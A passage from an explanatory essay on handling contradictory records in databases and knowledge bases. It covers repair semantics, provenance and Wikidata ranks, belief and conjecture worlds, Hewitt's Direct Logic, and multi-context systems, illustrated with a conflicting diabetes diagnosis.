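In one example, the records list the same person as an associate professor, a full professor, a clerk and the teacher of a course, and they also contain a separate conflict about a colleague. These conflicts give six repairs. When preferences are applied, three of the six are Pareto-optimal and two are completion-optimal. The two completion-optimal repairs disagree about the person's rank, but both keep the teaching record. Since only faculty members teach, the answer that the person is on the faculty now holds even under IAR.

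A rule that prefers later dates has the same weakness as belief revision, but a doctor who disagrees with the rule can rank it lower or delete it.

### How well do the systems work?

Bienvenu and Bourgaux's system, ORBITS, translates questions about repairs into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true. They tested it on two real datasets and a synthetic one about universities:

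| Data | Facts | Share in some conflict | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspections in New York and Chicago | 523,000 | 37% | 219,000 |
| US physicians | over 8 million | 2% | 2.7 million |
| Synthetic university data | 75,000 to 2 million | 3% to 46% | 2,000 to 3 million |

One question about the physicians had 1,739 possible answers. Without preferences, 1,655 of them held under IAR, another 7 under AR, and the remaining 77 only under brave semantics. The choice of semantics affected about 5% of the answers. This is encouraging for IAR, but it comes from only one question, and 98% of the facts in the dataset have no conflicts.

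Adding preferences made the answers more definite. When ORBITS used Pareto-optimal repairs with the densest set of preferences, 1,692 answers held under AR and 22 failed even under brave semantics. But bad preferences would make a hospital's answers just as definite. Bienvenu and Bourgaux assigned the preferences in this test at random, so there is no reason to think that the new answers were more accurate.

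The running times were good if the user picked the right method, but no method was best overall. With preferences, the fastest method for each of six questions about the physicians found the brave answers in 0.1 to 3.4 seconds. On the slowest of these questions, another method took more than nine minutes, and some ran out of time or memory. These times exclude finding the conflicts, which can take much longer. In the 2025 tests, finding the minimal conflicts in the largest synthetic dataset took at most 42 seconds when every conflict involved two facts, but more than 45 hours when a few involved ten.

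The 2026 evaluation is the first to include globally optimal repairs, along with a faster approximation called the grounded semantics. The grounded semantics first accepts every fact that the user prefers to all the facts it conflicts with, as well as every fact that has no conflicts. It then eliminates any fact that conflicts with an accepted one, unless the user prefers it to the accepted one. Next, it accepts any fact that the user prefers to all the conflicting facts that remain, and it repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For example, suppose p conflicts with q, q conflicts with r, and the user prefers p to q and q to r. The method accepts p, which eliminates q, and then accepts r. Any answer it gives also holds under IAR, whichever of the three kinds of optimal repair the hospital uses.

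In most of these tests, Bienvenu and colleagues used synthetic datasets of about 75,000 facts and allowed ten minutes per answer. In the one with the most conflicts, 44% of the facts were in dispute. With one of the sets of preferences, there were 1,641 possible answers, and the grounded semantics accepted 1,500 of them. For the other 141, the results under AR were:

| Kind of repair | Accepted | Undecided after ten minutes |
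|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 26 | 0 |
| Completion-optimal | 20 | 56 |
| Globally optimal | 9 | 82 |

The falling number of accepted answers is misleading because the program did not finish the last row. Any answer that holds in all the Pareto-optimal repairs also holds in all the globally optimal ones, so a completed run would have accepted at least 26. Bienvenu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying Pareto-optimal repairs first and using the slower check of globally optimal repairs only for answers that remain unsettled.

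Computing the grounded facts for this dataset took about two minutes, and a hospital would need to do it only once before answering many questions. The method ran out of memory on some datasets with two million facts, so it isn't ready for every hospital. Still, it seems the best place to start, since it settled more than 90% of the answers without searching through repairs.

### Explaining a missing answer

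A doctor may also want to know why the program didn't return an answer. Some researchers explain this by citing the stored facts that block it. AR doesn't return T1, for instance, because T2 is on file. Haak and colleagues instead use what logicians call abduction, looking for facts that would produce the answer if they were added.

In their example, a diabetic patient has passed out. A glucose monitor recorded a high reading and a finger-prick test recorded a low one, and no reading can be both. The rules are:

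- a high or a low reading means a glycemic crisis;
- a high reading and an insulin overdose mean a diabetic coma;
- a glycemic crisis and ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) mean a diabetic coma.

Under brave semantics, either an insulin overdose or ketoacidosis would explain a coma. Under AR semantics, only ketoacidosis would. The overdose explains the coma only if the high reading is correct, whereas ketoacidosis relies on a glycemic crisis, which is present in both repairs. Haak and colleagues conclude that a cautious doctor should investigate ketoacidosis first. The example is medically inaccurate, since too much insulin lowers blood sugar. The method finds explanations that don't depend on which reading is wrong, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

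When stored facts are consistent, an explanation normally has to be consistent with all of them. No explanation can meet that requirement when the facts already conflict, so Haak and colleagues consider requiring instead that an explanation create no new conflicts. This is usually reasonable, but it can rule out a correct explanation that contradicts a false entry.

Under AR, adding a fact to an explanation can also make it fail, and adding another can make it work again. Suppose a patient has no diagnosis on file, and the doctor wants to explain why the patient has diabetes. Adding T1 explains it. Adding both T1 and a test result that rules out type 1 does not, because one repair then contains only the test result. Adding T2 as well makes the explanation work again, because one repair contains T1 and the other contains T2.

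In DL-Lite, it is easy to decide whether any explanation exists, partly because the observation itself counts as one ("the patient has diabetes because the patient has diabetes"). Excluding that useless explanation makes the problem coNP-complete under AR. The problem is harder still in EL⊥, which can express rules with several conditions, such as the ones about comas. *The More the Merrier* (2026) studies explanations in EL⊥ that must meet several requirements at once.

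### What if a rule is wrong?

Every method in this section treats the rules as correct and attributes any conflict to the facts. Suppose that the rule against having both types is wrong, and that this patient has both. Then every entry on file is correct, but none of the four semantics can return "type 1 and type 2", and IAR does not even return D.

A designer can test how much an answer depends on a rule by letting the program drop the rule as if it were another stored fact. In the diabetes example, D and O still follow from the maximal consistent subset that omits the rule against having both types, but "the patient has exactly one type" does not.

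The restaurant data give a practical reason to run such tests. The published files had no constraints; researchers added them later. When 37% of the entries violate constraints like these, it is quite possible that some of the constraints are too strict. For example, an inspector might have visited a restaurant twice when the rule allowed only one visit. A repair would then discard a correct record, regardless of how fast the solver is.

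Allowing only repairs that delete facts also means assuming that nothing is missing. In Mahmood and colleagues' example, every repair removes the human resources department because it has no employees on file, but somebody may have forgotten to enter them. Some database researchers allow repairs that add facts. Such a repair would keep the department and record that it has at least one employee whose name nobody has entered.

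## What does recording the source of each statement achieve?

Repairs leave the stored facts unchanged, but the clinic's entry is still a claim about the patient. A hospital can instead store it as a claim about the clinic, "the clinic reported type 1", and store the laboratory's entry as "the laboratory reported type 2". The two entries no longer contradict each other, because both departments did make these reports. The rule that no patient has both types doesn't prevent two departments from reporting different types.

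If the hospital stores all three entries in the diabetes example this way and keeps the three rules, the patient could be in any of eight states. In one of them, every source is wrong, and the patient has no diabetes and a blood group other than O. The program therefore can't derive T1, T2, D or O. Explosion is no longer a danger, but the program can derive nothing about this patient beyond what the rules imply about every patient.

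Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, stress that whether an attribution is true is independent of whether its content is true. Archbishop Ussher did date the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, but he was wrong. It would be false to attribute the statement that Picasso painted *Guernica* to Giorgio Vasari, who wrote about painters in the sixteenth century, even though the statement is true. Attributions can therefore also conflict with each other. If one log records that the clinic reported type 1 and another records that it did not, the hospital has a contradiction about what the clinic reported, rather than about the patient.

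### Named graphs and statements about statements

Provenance is the record of who stated something, when, and on what basis. Much of the practical work on it uses RDF, the standard data format of the semantic web. Every statement in RDF is a triple of subject, predicate and object ("patient 17", "has", "type 1 diabetes"), and a set of triples is called a graph.

The simplest way to record sources is to put each source's triples in a separate named graph and add triples about that name. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) from W3C, the consortium that maintains web standards, shows how to record a graph's publisher and licence this way. It also notes that RDF has no standard way to tell other users that a graph's name identifies its source. If someone downloads the hospital's data and merges the graphs, the merged graph will contain the contradiction again.

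RDF 1.2 also lets one triple refer to another without asserting it. In an example from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell. The claim gets its own identifier, one triple links that identifier to the proposition about Alice, and other triples record that it is a claim and that Bob made it. The proposition counts as a fact only if somebody also stores it as an ordinary triple. W3C explicitly allows an unasserted statement to contradict another.

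RDF has allowed statements about statements since its first draft, but according to KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), a talk at a knowledge graph conference, people found them cumbersome and nobody properly defined their meaning. RDF 1.2 fixes much of this, though the RDF4J project, which maintains a software library for RDF, warns that not every database can store such statements directly.

Scientists who want others to cite individual claims can use nanopublications, which keep a claim, its provenance and its publication details in three separate graphs. *Representing provenance and track changes of cultural heritage metadata in RDF* (2023) describes another method, which gives each conjectured triple its own predicate, so a search for a painting's creator can't return a conjecture as a fact.

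### A disputed painting on Wikidata

Wikidata is a public database that volunteers edit. Each statement has a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated) and can have references, which give the source of a value, and qualifiers, which add details such as a date. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* separates a value's source from its rank, which shows which value the community considers most correct. A reputable source can be wrong, so a reference only shows where a value comes from. Editors aren't supposed to use ranks to push their own views. They argue on the item's discussion page instead, and a qualifier can name whoever disputes a statement.

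Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, show what happens to a disputed painting, *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*:

1. One statement names Raphael as the creator and has normal rank.
2. Another names Gianfrancesco Penni and has preferred rank.
3. Wikidata's software ignores any deprecated statements and looks for the highest rank among the rest. Here that is Penni's.
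4. The software publishes an ordinary triple with Penni as the painting's creator. It publishes none for Raphael, although his statement stays on file.

A simple query reads only the ordinary triples, so it returns Penni. A longer query can retrieve both attributions with their ranks, qualifiers and references. Wikimedia's *RDF binding* describes two corresponding exports, a full one with every statement and a "truthy" one with only the best-ranked statements.

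Editors choose the ranks, but nobody directly makes the decision in step 4. If an editor lowered Penni to normal rank, the software would publish both triples, and a simple query would return two creators, as if they had made the painting together. If a hospital used this system and gave both diagnoses normal rank, it would publish T1 and T2 as facts. A classical reasoner could then combine them with the rule that no patient can have both types and derive any statement.

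The ordinary triple also omits the statement's qualifiers. Wikidata describes Giacomo Balla's *Abstract Speed + Sound* as "possibly" part of a triptych, but the triple records it as part of a triptych without the "possibly".

Wikidata's model can record much more disagreement than editors enter. Di Pasquale and colleagues found attribution debates for only 0.4% of the visual artworks in Wikidata, compared with 8.5% in the RKD images collection, a catalogue of Dutch art. The RKD deliberately collects rejected attributions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but they reasonably suspect that Wikidata's many overlapping options for recording disagreement discourage people from doing so. Of the 111,641 statements about visual artworks that had a qualifier expressing doubt, 96% used "circa". Editors had given a reason for 769 of the 3,057 deprecated statements about these artworks, and for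 two of the 2.8 million deprecated statements about stars.

### Conflicts that disappear with a date or a unit

Some conflicts can be resolved without choosing between sources, because the statements were incomplete. Suppose the clinic records a patient's fasting blood glucose as 7.0 and the laboratory records 126 for the same sample. These entries are inconsistent under a rule that each sample has only one value, but the clinic uses millimoles per litre and the laboratory uses milligrams per decilitre. A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams and a litre contains ten decilitres, so one unit on the clinic's scale equals about 18 on the laboratory's. Since 7.0 × 18 = 126, both entries record the same concentration.

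A sample taken six months later that gives 5.5 on the clinic's scale doesn't conflict with 7.0 either, provided the hospital records both dates. The rule also has to change from "one glucose value per patient", which would still flag a conflict, to "one value per sample, after conversion to the same unit". Results of 7.0 and 5.5 for the same sample in the same unit would still conflict, and somebody should check the equipment.

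Wikidata gives similar examples: a school can have different numbers of students in 2012 and 2021, and a river can have different lengths depending on how people measure it. Under Wikidata's rules, values that used to be true should get start and end dates, and only values that were never true should be deprecated. For example, Wikidata records two dates of death for Balzac. Course slides from UMBC, an American university, show them as 18 and 19 August 1850, with the later one deprecated as an "incorrect value".

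Editors don't always follow this rule. Di Pasquale and colleagues mention a print that moved from copyright into the public domain, and the statement marked as deprecated had once been correct. A reader who sees only the rank can't tell whether a deprecated statement is out of date or was always wrong.

Dates don't help with the two diabetes diagnoses, because both concern the patient's present condition, but knowing how each source defines its terms might. If the laboratory writes "type 2" whenever it fails to find the antibodies typical of type 1, its entry reports only that it didn't find them. Some people with type 1 don't have these antibodies, so the two entries wouldn't contradict each other, and the hospital would have a good reason to rename the laboratory's label.

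But a designer can make any two statements compatible by adding enough qualifiers. For example, "7.0 according to the first machine" does not contradict "5.5 according to the second". Qualifiers resolve a conflict only if the user can also tell from them which value answers the question. For the glucose results, the user can tell this from the unit but not from the machine's name.

### Knowledge, belief and conjecture

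A rank or a reference doesn't show how a source's claim relates to the facts. Vitali and Pasqual argue that "X knows", "X believes" and "X supposes" express different relations, and that most systems ignore the difference. Their framework, DEC, is named after the logics of belief, knowledge and conjecture (doxastic, epistemic and conjectural). It puts each source's statements in a separate "world" and keeps a shared core, misleadingly called "reality", of what the database currently accepts as fact.

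Let r be the set of accepted facts and w the set of statements in one source's world. The label that a designer gives the source then determines what may pass between them:

| Label | Relation to the facts | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | w is part of r | the source's statements become facts |
| Belief | none required | nothing |
| Conjecture | r is part of w | all the facts enter the source's world |

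A designer can also share background statements, such as a list of disease types, across reality and all three kinds of world. Another label, used for exact quotations, blocks all inference.

In modal logic notation, □A means that A holds in the source's world. Every such world satisfies □(A → B) → (□A → □B), so reasoning inside it uses only what that world contains. A consistent world also satisfies □A → ¬□¬A, which means it never contains both a statement and its negation. For knowledge, we add □A → A, so that whatever holds in the source's world is also true in reality. For conjecture, we add A → □A, so that every fact also holds in the source's world. A world with both the knowledge and conjecture rules would be identical to reality.

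Conjecture also requires the database to leave some statements undecided. If it were consistent and had already settled every statement as true or false, it would have no room for a hypothesis.

Suppose the hospital shares its diabetes rules and labels the registry's entry as knowledge, so that O is a fact. What happens next depends on the label for the two departments:

- Knowledge: T1 and T2 both become facts and the contradiction returns. Vitali and Pasqual simply require reality to be consistent, so the hospital may not do this.
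- Belief: the clinic's world contains T1 and D, and the laboratory's contains T2 and D. Neither contains O.
- Conjecture: the facts enter both worlds, giving T1, D and O in one and T2, D and O in the other.

The conjectural worlds are the two repairs from consistent query answering, with their consequences added. But D is not in reality under either of the last two labels, although both departments' worlds contain it. The framework has no rule that promotes what the sources agree on, so a doctor who wants to know whether the patient has diabetes must query both worlds and compare the answers. (Vitali and Pasqual leave rules for passing statements directly between sources to future work.)

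### *Salvator Mundi* and the detection of disagreement

Vitali and Pasqual's main example is the painting *Salvator Mundi*. The art historian Martin Kemp attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. At least six other theories have expert support, including some in favour of Leonardo's pupils Boltraffio or Salaì. If a museum labels Kemp's attribution as a belief, the statement that Leonardo painted it holds only in Kemp's world.

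In at least three of the theories, Leonardo is an author, alone or with others. Vitali and Pasqual insist on keeping the theories separate even where they share a claim, because scholars accept or abandon a theory as a whole. They are right to separate the evidence, since a good argument for a collaboration is not an argument that Leonardo worked alone. But separating the conclusions as well seems too strict. If Leonardo had some part in the painting under every surviving theory, a curator could reasonably say that he worked on it.

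To detect a disagreement, the program combines two worlds and checks whether they can be true together. If a world conflicts with reality, the program labels it "delusional" but keeps it on file. Statements that name different creators don't automatically contradict each other, because the artists may have collaborated. A designer can therefore declare the predicate "creator" closed, which makes different creators for the same work incompatible. In one example, the database accepts that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and the closed predicate exposes the conflict with a theory that Edward de Vere wrote it. The declaration is crude for *Salvator Mundi*, because a theory that names both Leonardo and a pupil as creators would contradict itself.

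The definition of disagreement also covers only two worlds at a time. If the rule against having both types of diabetes came from a third source instead of the shared background, the clinic and the laboratory would not disagree, and neither would conflict with the third source. The inconsistency would appear only when the program combined all three.

If experts eventually agree on a conjecture A, the museum can "settle" it by adding it to the facts, so that r becomes r ∪ {A}. *Semantics of Conjectures* (2021), a forerunner of DEC, calls this step "collapse to reality". The old conjecture remains as a record.

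Settling only adds facts, but the history of peptic ulcers, which Vitali and Pasqual also describe, shows that accepted facts sometimes need to be removed. For much of the twentieth century, doctors mainly blamed stress, lifestyle and stomach acid. A rival theory from the early 1980s, that a bacterium causes ulcers, later became generally accepted, and more recently stress has again been proposed as a contributing factor. A database that had settled on stress and acid as the only causes would have labelled the bacterial theory delusional until somebody removed the accepted fact. Because the label depends on what the database accepts, it is a poor reason to ignore a theory.

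### The Superman problem

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent. If a program may always replace one name with another for the same person, it will conclude that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly, which is false. Worries about such inferences have discouraged people from letting programs reason about quoted statements at all.

In Vitali and Pasqual's approach, an identity statement applies only in the worlds that contain it. If "Superman is Clark Kent" is a fact and Lois's statement is labelled as a belief, the identity doesn't enter her world, so the program can't substitute one name for the other there. If her statement were labelled as a conjecture instead, every fact would enter her world, including the identity, and she would end up supposing that Clark Kent can fly.

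The storage format can also reintroduce the problem. Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), the proposition that a quoted triple denotes depends only on what its three parts denote. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" denote the same man, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are one proposition, and anybody who believes it under one name believes it under the other. Vitali and Pasqual acknowledge that the format affects how well a belief is isolated, but they also present DEC as leaving RDF 1.2's semantics unchanged. Named graphs are the safer choice for beliefs because a program can reason about each graph separately.

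A hospital often wants to substitute one patient number for another when both refer to the same person. If patient 17 turns out to be patient 42, the clinic's report about patient 17 should appear in both files, even if nobody at the clinic knew about the second number. Blocking the substitution could hide a diagnosis, though it makes sense when the record is meant to capture how somebody thinks.

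### What the prototype does

Vitali and Pasqual have built a working prototype as an add-on to Apache Jena Fuseki, a server for RDF data. It finds the worlds in a dataset, copies statements between them as their labels require, and runs an ordinary reasoner on each world. Users can query the results in the usual way. The checks for disagreement are optional because they can be slow.

Copying is simple but takes a lot of storage and computation. With 10,000 facts and 300 conjectures, the program would store three million copies, and comparing 300 worlds in pairs would take 44,850 checks. The evaluation so far consists of small worked examples, such as one in which Bruce believes that whales are fish. These show that the rules can run on existing software. Vitali and Pasqual leave a systematic study of how the method scales to future work. Nobody has yet shown that curators would apply the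 labels consistently, and Wikidata's experience with qualifiers gives reason to doubt that they would.

### Does attribution only postpone the choice?

A doctor who asks which type of diabetes the patient has doesn't want a list of who said what. Attribution removes the contradiction by no longer saying anything about the patient, and to get an answer the hospital has to put some of it back. Each assumption about the sources rules out some of the eight possibilities:

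| Assumption added to the reports | Possibilities left | What follows about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | nothing beyond the rules |
| the registry is right | 4 | O |
| the registry and at least one department are right | 2 | D and O |
| the registry and the clinic are right | 1 | T1, D, O and "not T2" |
| all three are right | 0 | everything |

So the objection is correct that attribution doesn't determine which department is right. Somebody still has to decide which sources to believe, perhaps using estimates of their reliability.

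But the hospital can make this choice separately for each use, just as it can pick a stricter or looser query semantics for each question. It can assume that at least one department is right when it invites patients for eye examinations, and accept neither diagnosis when a doctor has to choose a treatment. If it had deleted one entry, it would have made the same choice for both uses.

The hospital can also reverse its choice. If the clinic turns out to have tested the wrong person's blood, the hospital stops accepting that report and T1 no longer follows. The laboratory's report is still stored, so nobody has to reconstruct it. This works only if the program also tracks which reports each conclusion depends on, as de Kleer's system does. If T1 was already copied to another database as an ordinary triple, withdrawing the clinic's report won't remove it there.

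If one ward accepts the clinic's diagnosis and another accepts the laboratory's, the same patient may get two incompatible treatments, even though each ward's reasoning is consistent. The hospital therefore needs to settle on one set of assumptions for each treatment plan before treatment starts, because correcting the database later won't undo a wrong dose.

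## How do independent knowledge bases reason together?

A hospital that owns all its records can settle on one set of assumptions before it treats a patient. But suppose the clinic, laboratory and pharmacy are separate companies that exchange data. The clinic can't delete the laboratory's entries, and the laboratory won't show anyone its whole database. The companies also use different terms and update their records at different times.

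In *Paraconsistent Reasoning for the Semantic Web*, Schaffert, Bry and colleagues give the example of a train to Paris. The German railway company may list a different arrival time than the French one because nobody has entered construction work in France into the German system. The researchers expect such contradictions to remain frequent on the web, since nobody manages it centrally.

Devices in a single building can also disagree about what is going on in a room, because they have access to different data and apply different standards of trust. *Resolving conflicts in knowledge for ambient intelligence*, by Homola, Patkos and colleagues, surveys methods for handling such conflicts in "smart" homes and hospitals, where many small devices observe people and try to help them.

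Even finding out whether the records agree is hard. Suppose the clinic and the laboratory both have type 1 on file, and after a new test, both change it to type 2 at 9:03. A program that reads the clinic's record at 9:01 and the laboratory's at 9:05 will find a conflict, although the two records never differed.

### Hewitt's case against expecting consistency

In Carl Hewitt's actor model of computing, independent programs interact only by sending messages. A network in this model has no well-defined overall state, and nobody can deduce in advance the order in which messages will arrive. If that is right, there may be no definite answer to whether a whole network is consistent at a given moment.

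In *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*, Hewitt (2008) argues that large systems are always inconsistent. Different groups maintain a large software system's code, documentation, and use cases (descriptions of how people use and test it). When the groups discover a contradiction, they negotiate and revise these parts, but the new versions contain new contradictions that nobody has located yet. Hewitt says that the economy relies on software with tens of thousands of known inconsistencies, and that physics has progressed for decades despite the conflict between general relativity and quantum mechanics.

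He therefore wants people to aim for "inconsistency robustness", meaning good performance despite permanent inconsistency. He rejects belief revision because no revision could make a large system consistent. His objection to probability is much weaker. He argues that the present moment has a probability near 0, because so many accidents led to it, and also near 1, because it is real. But those are the probabilities before and after learning what happened, so they don't conflict.

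### Direct Logic

Hewitt's Direct Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism, which FDE, LP and mbC all lack. To prevent explosion, it drops three other classical rules:

- addition, the step from A to "A or B";
- excluded middle, the law "A or not A";
- classical proof by contradiction, which rejects an assumption if a contradiction follows once you have made it.

Lewis's argument uses the addition rule. As with the theorem-proving programs in the first section, once the records contain a contradiction, classical proof by contradiction can reject any assumption, including the assumption that the patient is not a stone. Direct Logic keeps a narrower version of proof by contradiction, which rejects an assumption only if the assumption itself implies the contradiction, in a stricter sense of "imply".

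Excluded middle causes trouble less directly. If S means that the patient is a stone, then by this law "T1 or S" is either true or not, which implies "T1, or not T1, or S". If the records contain both T1 and "not T1", disjunctive syllogism removes the first two options and leaves S. Hewitt also has to restrict absorption, the equivalence of A with "A or (A and B)", because the distributive law turns the longer statement into one that implies "A or B", which would bring addition back.

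In the diabetes example, Direct Logic gives D and O, along with T1, T2 and their negations. Hewitt's "but" construct lets a program attach the opposing conclusion to an answer, so a doctor who asked about type 1 would learn that there is a case for and against it. The logic, which Hewitt calls "just a bookkeeping system", doesn't choose between them. As in other logics without addition, the rule about yearly eye examinations fails for a patient with only type 1 on file.

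Hewitt illustrates the logic with Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. His rules include that sane people are obliged to fly, that people who are obliged to fly do so, and that anyone who flies is crazy and so not obliged to. With the fact that Yossarian is sane, they imply both that he flies and that he doesn't. Hewitt says that classical logic also implies that the moon flies an aircraft, and that Direct Logic avoids this. But the conclusion about the moon doesn't depend on Yossarian at all:

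1. The moon is not obliged to fly (a background fact).
2. Anyone sane is obliged to fly, so the moon is not sane.
3. Anyone who is not obliged to fly and doesn't fly is sane. Since the moon is not sane, it is obliged to fly or it flies.
4. It is not obliged to fly, so it flies.

The statements in these steps are consistent, but the rule in step 3 is a mistake. It makes no sense for moons, and tolerating contradictions would not correct it. The steps seem to use only inferences that Hewitt keeps (contraposition, the usual laws for "not", and disjunctive syllogism), so it is hard to see how Direct Logic avoids the conclusion.

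Hewitt proposes replacing classical logic with Direct Logic as the standard mathematical foundation of computer science. He calls it a minimal fix, because adding classical proof by contradiction to it restores classical logic. He also has a classical version for mathematics, in which he proves that mathematics is consistent. If mathematics were inconsistent, it would prove both a statement and its negation. Whatever mathematics proves is true, so both would be true, which is impossible.

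Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of the usual kind, whose theorems a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. Hewitt argues that mathematics as a whole is not a theory of that kind. His *Strong Types for Direct Logic* (2017) also restricts how expressions may combine, which he says blocks all known paradoxes. Even if his proof of consistency is correct, it offers little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. Hewitt grants that the classical version of his logic is useful only if mathematics is consistent.

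### Do practitioners need a new logic?

Hewitt (2013) defended his views in *"Hidden" contradictions*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, but conceded that the subject was "still in its infancy". He claimed that inconsistencies in software cause "bridges to fall down" with alarming regularity. Chow (2013) asked him for a specific case, and asked what he meant by "inconsistency" if not a bug. Chow then complained that Hewitt's reply had answered neither question.

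Hewitt writes that people often call the inconsistencies "bugs". But a program can do the wrong thing without anyone having asserted a contradiction. His better examples are mismatches between code and documentation, which contradict each other if we read both as claims about what the program does.

Hamilton (2013) thought it was a category mistake to make logic responsible for conflicting records, since the conflicts come from dates, beliefs and errors that a designer should represent properly. Another participant, Steven Ericsson-Zenith, warned against accepting a lack of rigour. Hewitt replied that logics for inconsistent information are rigorous, and that proof by contradiction is an unwise way to draw conclusions about large software systems. He is right about proof by contradiction if nobody has separated the contradictory parts from the rest.

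Sanders (2013) asked whether people in applications abandon classical logic, or still think classically and contain the damage from inconsistent information. He had seen examples only of the latter. Hewitt's logic provides some containment, because it marks each inference with the theory in which it holds. Hewitt borrows an anecdote from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which Africans tell Portuguese visitors that their idols are both divine and made by hand, which the visitors think is impossible. Each side's view is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if someone combines the two.

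### From contexts to bridge rules

The AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed making such boundaries explicit. He wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c". For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but a historian of the London police shouldn't rely on it. Separate rules specify which statements a program may carry from one context to another.

Cyc, a very large, hand-written knowledge base of common sense begun in the 1980s, uses "microtheories" for this purpose. Each microtheory groups statements that share assumptions and should be consistent, but the knowledge base as a whole need not be. A microtheory can also inherit everything in a more general one. In the diabetes example, the clinic's and the laboratory's microtheories could both inherit the shared rules. Querying the clinic's microtheory would then return T1 and D, while querying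 the laboratory's would return T2 and D. But a third microtheory that inherited from both would contain the contradiction.

Multi-context systems pass on selected statements instead. Early versions required every context to use the same kind of logic, until Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter removed this restriction in 2007 (Weinzierl 2011, *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management*). A context can now be a database, an ontology or a program of rules. The framework requires only the sets of statements ("belief sets") that the context accepts for a given knowledge base. A context may accept several belief sets, as when two treatments are equally good, or none.

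A bridge rule adds a statement to one context because of what holds in others. It has the form

(k : s) ← (c₁ : p₁), …, (cⱼ : pⱼ), not (cⱼ₊₁ : pⱼ₊₁), …, not (cₘ : pₘ).

The rule adds s to context k if p₁ to pⱼ are all present in their contexts and the remaining statements are all absent from theirs. "Not" therefore means only that a context doesn't contain the statement, whether or not the context denies it.

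The meaning of a multi-context system is defined by its equilibria. Suppose S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) contains one belief set for each context. S is an equilibrium if each context accepts its belief set once the conclusions of the bridge rules that apply in S are added to the contexts' knowledge bases. In symbols, Sᵢ ∈ ACCᵢ(kbᵢ ∪ appᵢ(S)) for every i, where kbᵢ is the context's own knowledge base, appᵢ(S) is what the bridge rules add to it, and ACCᵢ gives the belief sets that the context accepts. The system is inconsistent if it has no equilibrium.

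### An insulin decision with no equilibrium

Suppose the clinic's context contains T1 and the laboratory's contains T2, each with the shared rules. A treatment system has one rule of its own, which forbids both giving and withholding insulin. Two bridge rules connect them:

- r₁: (treatment : give insulin) ← (clinic : T1)
- r₂: (treatment : withhold insulin) ← (laboratory : T2)

(These rules are too simple for real medicine, because some people with type 2 also need insulin.)

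The clinic's only acceptable belief set contains T1 and D, and the laboratory's contains T2 and D. Both bridge rules therefore apply, and the treatment system receives both instructions. It has no acceptable belief set that contains both, so there is no equilibrium, even though the clinic's records and the laboratory's are each consistent.

This assumes that the treatment system rejects contradictory input. If it instead accepted everything that follows from contradictory input in classical logic, its belief set would contain every statement, including a recommendation for every drug, and the multi-context system would still count as consistent.

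In *Finding Explanations of Inconsistency in Multi-Context Systems*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues (2012) look for repairs to the bridge rules, because the owners of the contexts may not let anyone change their data. A diagnosis is a pair (D₁, D₂) such that the system has an equilibrium once you remove the rules in D₁ and make the rules in D₂ unconditional. Making a rule unconditional helps when the inconsistency arises because the rule did not apply. They assume that every context is consistent without the bridge rules, so removing all of the rules always restores an equilibrium.

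The insulin example has two minimal diagnoses:

- ({r₁}, ∅): the treatment system ignores the clinic and withholds insulin, which could kill a patient with type 1.
- ({r₂}, ∅): it ignores the laboratory and gives insulin, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar in a patient who doesn't need it.

Removing both rules is also a diagnosis, but not a minimal one. The treatment system would then give no instruction, and a doctor would have to decide. That is arguably the best of the three outcomes, so preferring the smallest change is a poor guide here.

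A designer who foresees the conflict can prevent it by adding "not (laboratory : T2)" to r₁ and "not (clinic : T1)" to r₂, plus a third rule that alerts a doctor when both diagnoses are present. But, as Eiter and colleagues stress, systems with many contexts have too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

### Choosing among repairs

Eiter and Weinzierl, in *Preference-Based Inconsistency Management in Multi-Context Systems (Extended Abstract)*, describe a hospital that connects a patient database, a medication system and a billing system. A patient needs insulin but is allergic to animal insulin, and the patient's insurer pays only for animal insulin. The medication system therefore recommends human insulin, the billing system rejects it, and there is no equilibrium. Each of the four minimal diagnoses changes one bridge rule:

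| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Stop telling the medication system about the illness | The hospital ignores the illness |
| Stop telling the billing system about human insulin | The hospital doesn't bill for the correct medicine |
| Stop telling the billing system who the insurer is | The insurer probably gets a bill that it won't pay |
| Allow animal insulin unconditionally | The patient may receive a drug that causes an allergic reaction |

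All four changes are equally small, but most people would rather lose the price of some insulin than harm the patient. Eiter and Weinzierl add a context that observes which repair is in force, so that designers can express such preferences in any language they like. To rule out a repair, the designer makes this context accept no belief set when it observes that repair. To compare two repairs, the method builds two copies of the whole system, and the added context observes both. Ruling out repairs this way is no harder, in the worst case, than finding minimal diagnoses, but finding the most preferred repair is harder.

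The best way to use these methods depends on what the system controls. Eiter and colleagues want a person to make the final choice, so that a hospital, for example, overrides an allergy warning only after a doctor approves. Homola and colleagues want smart buildings to resolve conflicts without bothering their users. Automatic resolution seems fine for a dispute about dimming the lights, but not for one about insulin.

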